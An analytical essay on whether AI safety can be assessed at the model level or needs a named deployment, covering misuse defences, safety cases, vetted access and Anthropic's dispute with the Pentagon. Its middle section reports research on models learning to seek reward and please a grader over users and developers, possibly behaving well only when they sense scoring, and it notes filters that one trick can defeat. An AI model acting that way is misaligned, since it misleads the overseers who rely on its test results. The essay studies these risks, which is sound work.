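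Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biology and disinformation. Most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist might ask are ordinary questions about synthetic biology. Someone spreading disinformation can ask for an accurate news summary and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences placed where attackers use the outputs, such as email scanners and lists of blocked websites. They consider it pointless to ask whether a model can be misused, because every model can be. They would still keep *red teaming*, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, but as an early warning of what attackers can do.

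The essay is mostly about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor think its argument applies less strongly to accidents, bias and *reward hacking*, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. They also accept that a model should refuse to produce child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, agrees with a number of these points but objects to the blanket statement. He thinks safeguards sometimes make sense in the model itself, and sometimes in the system around it or the place where people use it. The original essay allows exceptions, so the two sides are closer than their titles suggest. They still need a way to tell which harms call for safeguards in the model and which call for safeguards elsewhere.

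The decision threshold offers one way to tell which safety tests can wait for a named use. A model has to answer or refuse without knowing who is asking. Suppose one in 10,000 requests to write an email comes from a fraudster. Refusing them all is right only if one phishing email does more harm than turning away 9,999 honest people, which is hard to believe when scanners will catch many of the emails anyway. Now suppose one in 100 requests for a way to make a virus more contagious comes from someone who would use it. Refusing them all is right if that one use is worse than turning away 99 researchers, and almost anyone would agree that it is.

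An evaluator can test for the second kind of harm before anyone names a use, because the answer is the same for any plausible mix of users. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument in a correction to their essay. A model can't tell whether the person in a sexual image consented, so it can block non-consensual images only by refusing to make any sexual images. They consider that restriction worthwhile, but not a refusal to write emails.

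Narayanan and Kapoor also want evaluators to measure *marginal risk*, which is how much a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. In 2024 they thought a chatbot added little to the risk of bioterrorism, because the information was already online and the hard steps were in the laboratory. Evaluators have to repeat that judgement for each new model, since one that can troubleshoot an experiment adds more than one that repeats a textbook. Narayanan and Kapoor want outsiders to lead this work because they doubt that developers will look hard enough. A developer that builds the best hacking system it can from its own model may find that the system works and that it can't prevent others from doing the same. It would then have to admit that it knew this when it released the model.

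### Hazards of a model and hazards of an application

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) approaches the problem from safety engineering, which traditionally starts from a *hazard*, a situation that could cause harm in a particular setting. A humanoid robot in a care home might hurt a frail resident who moves unexpectedly, so the designers limit how hard it can push. In a factory, the same robot is more dangerous to maintenance staff, who need a way to disable it before they come close. The paper calls this approach "downstream" safety.

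Developers of frontier models mostly work "upstream", assessing what a model can do. Google DeepMind's safety framework, for example, set thresholds in four areas: acting autonomously, helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer systems and speeding up AI research. A safety engineer wouldn't yet call these capabilities hazards, because a model that can acquire computers and run more copies of itself might use them to cause a disaster, search for signs of cancer or make harmless pictures.

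Even so, these thresholds assume a rough idea of the user. The biology threshold distinguishes a model that helps non-experts make known threats from one that helps experts make new ones. To measure either, a tester has to decide what a non-expert knows or what equipment an expert has. Since even the upstream tests assume some context, the disagreement is partly about how detailed that context has to be.

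The car industry has tried testing parts before anyone knows which car they will go into. One of the three engineers advised on a flat electric motor that a manufacturer could fit at every wheel, on the rear axle alone or in several other arrangements. McDermid and colleagues found that analysing every possible arrangement was more complex than analysing an actual design. A language model has many more possible uses than a motor, so a developer could never test them all.

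They propose using general tests to find questions for the specific ones. Researchers know that models often fail when their inputs differ from the training data. A company building a self-driving car would turn this into a question about its own roads, such as whether German signs differ from French ones in meaning, or differ enough in size that the car recognises them too late. The company can use the general finding to decide what to test, but not to predict whether the car will crash.

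### What a good score leaves open

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, extend the argument from misuse to alignment. They distinguish evidence about a model's training, about its answers to fixed prompts, about its conversations with users, and about a whole system at work in an organisation. They write the behaviour of a deployed system as

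B = f(M, S, C),

where M is the model, S is everything built around it (instructions, memory, tools and the screen people use), and C is the setting, including the users and whoever supervises them.

Suppose a doctor asks about a drug interaction. In one hospital's system, the model answers immediately. Another hospital uses the same model but instructs it to ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies first. The two systems behave differently but would get the same score on a test of the model alone, so a good score can't establish that either system is safe.

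A bad score can be more informative. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can choose S and C. The developer then has to assume the worst case for both, and a test showing that the model can help someone make a nerve agent may be reason enough not to release it. A developer that supplies a single laboratory and controls the software around the model might reasonably go ahead despite the same result.

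Vishwarupe and colleagues had two trained coders, neither of them an author, score 16 benchmarks on eight features of interaction. None measured whether a model helps users check its answers, for example by citing sources or admitting uncertainty. Only one came close to measuring whether users could control how the model reached an answer. Even a benchmark that drew on more than a million real conversations still scored single responses.

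The first gap is serious for any use with a human reviewer, because a recruiter or a doctor can't properly check an output that gives her no way to find its mistakes. But Vishwarupe and colleagues chose influential benchmarks, so tests of this kind may exist elsewhere. Three of the eight features also come from their own earlier work. They accept that a different list would have produced a different audit.

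Another test covered three models in four setups: a plain chatbot, one that asked clarifying questions first, one that proposed a plan and waited for approval, and one with instructions to help users verify its answers. Coders who didn't know the setup scored the 180 transcripts, giving up to 2 points for supporting verification. With the verification instructions, Claude Opus 4.7's average rose from 0.42 to 2.00. GPT-4o, an older model, scored 0.33 in every setup. Llama 4 Scout responded weakly and did best as a plain chatbot.

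A hospital that switches models should therefore test its whole system again, because instructions that worked with the old model may have no effect on the new one. The experiment supports the paper's title less strongly, because the researchers varied the instructions in a test and no organisation was using the systems for its work. Under their own scheme, this is evidence about conversations rather than deployments. Before it has any customers, a developer could also measure how well a model follows verification instructions.

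They consider the objection that only general scores allow fair comparisons between laboratories, and reply that evaluators could hold the setup fixed while varying the model. They also want developers to replace the single alignment score with a profile of the deployments that the evidence supports.

### Traits that spread and traits that stay put

Some alignment problems may affect a model in every use. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (July 2026) examined whether this can teach a model to please the grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers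 another. Versions from later in the run were more likely to do what the grader wanted.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) gives a mathematical account of how traits spread during such training. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. Seeking reward is one such strategy, because every training task has a reward.

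Good behaviour instilled by training seems to spread less reliably. Jack Lindsey writes in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

These findings are compatible. A strategy that works in thousands of varied tasks is likely to become general, whereas a behavior trained in only a few kinds of conversation may stay limited to them. Trained standards can also persist, as when automated graders kept applying a conventional safety policy after researchers had changed it. Nobody can assume that a trait is general or narrow without testing it.

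Tests are more likely to miss a bad trait that is concentrated in a few uses than one that is spread evenly across all of them. Suppose a developer runs 300 tests, ten in each of 30 uses, and a bad trait appears in 2% of cases overall. If it appears at that rate in every use, the tests will miss it only about 0.2% of the time. If it appears every time in one in every 50 uses and never in the others, they will miss it about 55% of the time. When that happens, more tests in the same 30 uses won't help, because the trait doesn't appear in any of them.

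The work on reward-seeking therefore supports testing for that trait before anyone names a use, and treating a positive result as a warning for every use. It doesn't show how often released models behave this way, since the o3 versions had no safety training and the researchers had instilled the conflicting beliefs. Lindsey's observation supports repeating the tests of trained good behaviour in each important use. A chatbot that is honest in ordinary conversation may be less honest as an agent that has to report a failed task.

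Reward-seeking also makes a clean test result harder to trust, because the model may be behaving well in response to signs that it is being scored. A developer could check for this by giving the model tasks in which what the grader rewards conflicts with what the user wants, as Højmark and colleagues did. The developer would also have to identify what serves as the grader in a named use. For a health chatbot, it might be a satisfaction rating, and patients could give high ratings for reassurance they shouldn't have received.

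### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given way. Aerospace companies and hospitals have used them for years. McDermid and colleagues write that in many industries the developer starts the case early and updates it throughout the system's life, and that someone independent checks it before a regulator approves the system. They also review a proposal that adapts safety cases to advanced AI using four types of argument. The last column of the table is an inference from their descriptions.

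| Argument | What the developer claims | Does it need a named deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model can't cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting | No, if testers can bring out its full abilities |
| Control | Existing safeguards would prevent such an outcome | Yes, because safeguards differ between deployments |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause one but reliably behaves as intended | Partly, because good behaviour may not carry over |
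| Deference | A credible AI adviser says the model is safe | Yes, unless the adviser has considered every use |

Inability is the most convenient argument for a developer that doesn't know its customers, but it gets harder to make as models improve. The developer then has to rely more on the other three arguments, which provide less evidence about uses it hasn't examined.

McDermid and colleagues are sceptical of deference, because an adviser trained on the same data may share the model's blind spots. The same problem affects safeguards. If three filters each fail once in 100 attempts, and do so independently, all three will fail together about once in a million. If one trick defeats all of them, the failure rate could be as high as one in 100. Tests in which tens of per cent of attacks on a model succeed look alarming by the standards of industries where engineers aim for at most one dangerous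 failure in a million operations. Whether that alarm is justified depends on what a successful attack lets someone do, which the developers' frameworks mostly leave out.

In 2026, other critics with a background in safety assurance argued that the "alignment safety cases" written for frontier models depart too far from established methods to be very effective. They wanted developers to return to the foundations of that field, where a safety case covers a specific application in a defined environment. If a document calls a model safe in general, without specifying either, its argument can't be checked.

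A developer should consider at least two deployments from the start, because its own staff usually work with a model before the public does. Members of the public may try to misuse the model, so filters on harmful requests are important for release. Staff may use it without those filters and give it access to code and servers, so a safety case for internal use has to address whether the model would misuse that access. Passing the tests for one deployment is therefore little evidence that the model is safe in the other. Google DeepMind's framework makes a related distinction between controls that stop people stealing a model and controls on what users can get from it. The first kind matters even if the company never releases the model.

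### Access for vetted users

A developer can also choose its users. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, an initiative to deploy its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company briefed senior officials at several US agencies before making the model available outside the company. It later gave government partners access and committed substantial resources, at no charge to national security customers, to help secure critical software.

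A model that finds flaws in software is useful to both defenders and attackers, and their requests can look identical. Suppose a defender's access does one unit of good and an attacker's does 500 units of harm. Giving a group access is then worthwhile if fewer than one member in 501 is an attacker. If one member of the public in 100 is an attacker, releasing the model to everyone does more harm than good. Releasing the same model only to vetted users does far more good than harm if vetting reduces that share to one in 10,000.

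The same calculation is less favourable for dangerous biology. If one malicious user could do ten million times as much harm as an honest user does good, the share of malicious users would have to be below one in ten million, which no background check can establish. The developer would also have to limit what any one user could do, for example by withholding the most dangerous answers even from approved laboratories.

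Vetting can confirm who someone is more easily than what they will do. An approved defender may sell access, lose a password or start attacking competitors. Monitoring helps because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, an account with hundreds of requests is easier to judge than a single request. A restricted programme also gives the developer a named use to evaluate. The developer can count the flaws defenders fix before anyone exploits them and the accounts it has to close, neither of which a general test of hacking ability would measure.

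Safeguards designed for the public can also be too strict for specialists. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government and other companies to allow the agency uses that suited its mission and expertise.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used a separate version called Claude Gov since March 2025. According to the California court, this version records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts, and the monitoring can't stop the model. The limits on use are therefore only contractual. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous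 warfare.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave a different reason for each:

- Fully autonomous weapons select and attack targets with no human involved. Amodei wrote that current frontier models are "simply not reliable enough" for this and can't be relied on to exercise the judgement of trained troops. He supported partly autonomous weapons, thought fully autonomous ones might eventually prove critical to national defence, and said Anthropic had offered to help make them more reliable.
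- AI can assemble scattered records of people's movements, web browsing and associations into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Amodei considered mass surveillance of this kind incompatible with democratic values, even where it is legal, because the law hasn't caught up with the technology.

He listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the military work Claude was already doing. In most of these, a person can still reject the output before anyone acts on it, but a fully autonomous weapon makes the final decision itself.

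The Pentagon's main argument was about control. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI services contracts include "any lawful use" language. At a meeting in February, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to agree and said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk in March.

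In a four-page memo setting out the security case, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, that its terms restricted the department beyond what the law required, and that it had asked for an approval role in operational decisions. Michael said in a later declaration that Anthropic had suggested the Pentagon could call Anthropic for permission to make an exception to one of its limits. A commander could reasonably object to depending on that call. Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the exceptions covered broad areas of use and that no private company should be involved in operational decisions.

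Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon's position on similar grounds, arguing that a vendor creates operational uncertainty if it supplies mission-critical AI but reserves control over lawful military uses.

Two courts have ruled on the designation under different laws. The details of the ruling by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

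| | Northern District of California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the law covers | Sabotage or subversion by "an adversary" | "Any person" who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, by two votes to one |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising the government | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |

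The California court found no evidence that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. Once the model is running on the Pentagon's systems, the company can't access it, change it or shut it down. To change its behaviour, Anthropic has to supply a new model, which the Pentagon and cloud providers test on realistic prompts before anyone uses it. The government also conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

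The D.C. Circuit majority answered that the Pentagon can't use the same version forever, and that Anthropic shapes each new one through training. It held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" to mean deliberate and deceptive subversion, and thought Congress hadn't meant the law to cover a contractor that openly enforced its own restrictions.

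The designation upheld in Washington remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court hadn't decided by 20 November. That day, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably rehear the case, based on the court's record in three earlier cases.

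### Fitness for a use and the right to decide

Neither court had to decide whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon. Evidence could answer that question. Testers could measure how often the model mistakes a civilian for a combatant in realistic battle conditions, and compare its error rate with that of trained soldiers. Amodei's statement gives no error rates or pass mark, so an outsider can't check his conclusion or tell what result would change it.

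His conclusion is still plausible, and some of the arguments for the Pentagon support it. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, worried that "the model is still unpredictable". An unpredictable model is a poor choice for selecting and attacking targets without human review. Switching to another company's model wouldn't solve this if all such models are black boxes.

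Surveillance is different, because the main objection to it would remain even if Claude did it well. Anthropic did warn that the model might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which better testing could address. But a model that compiled accurate records on millions of people would be working as planned, and Amodei would object to it more as it improved. No evaluation can settle that disagreement, though legislators could by changing what the government may lawfully collect.

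Who has the right to decide is a separate question from who is correct. The Pentagon answers to an elected president and to Congress, and knows its operations better than a supplier does. Anthropic knows more about how its model fails. Neither is well placed to judge the evidence alone, since one sells the model and the other wants to use it. A drug company, by contrast, has to persuade the FDA, which neither sells the drug nor uses it. Some critics of military AI think that companies already have too much say over which risks are acceptable, and that this should be a democratic decision. Their argument supports having Congress set the rules at least as much as it supports letting the Pentagon decide.

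The two sides don't have to agree on who is right if each can walk away. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and the California court, while ruling for Anthropic, said the department was free to choose its AI vendor. It is harder to settle what the government may do to a company that refuses. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. A supplier in that position would have a strong reason to keep quiet about tests showing its model was unfit for a use the Pentagon wanted.

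Even a contract that both sides accepted might not stop decisions from gradually shifting to the model. If an officer spends a few seconds on each target the model suggests and approves them all, there is still a human in the loop, but the model is close to making the final decision. Anthropic couldn't detect this because it can't see how the Pentagon uses Claude. Someone with access to the classified records would have to count how often officers reject a suggestion and check whether they reject the mistaken ones.
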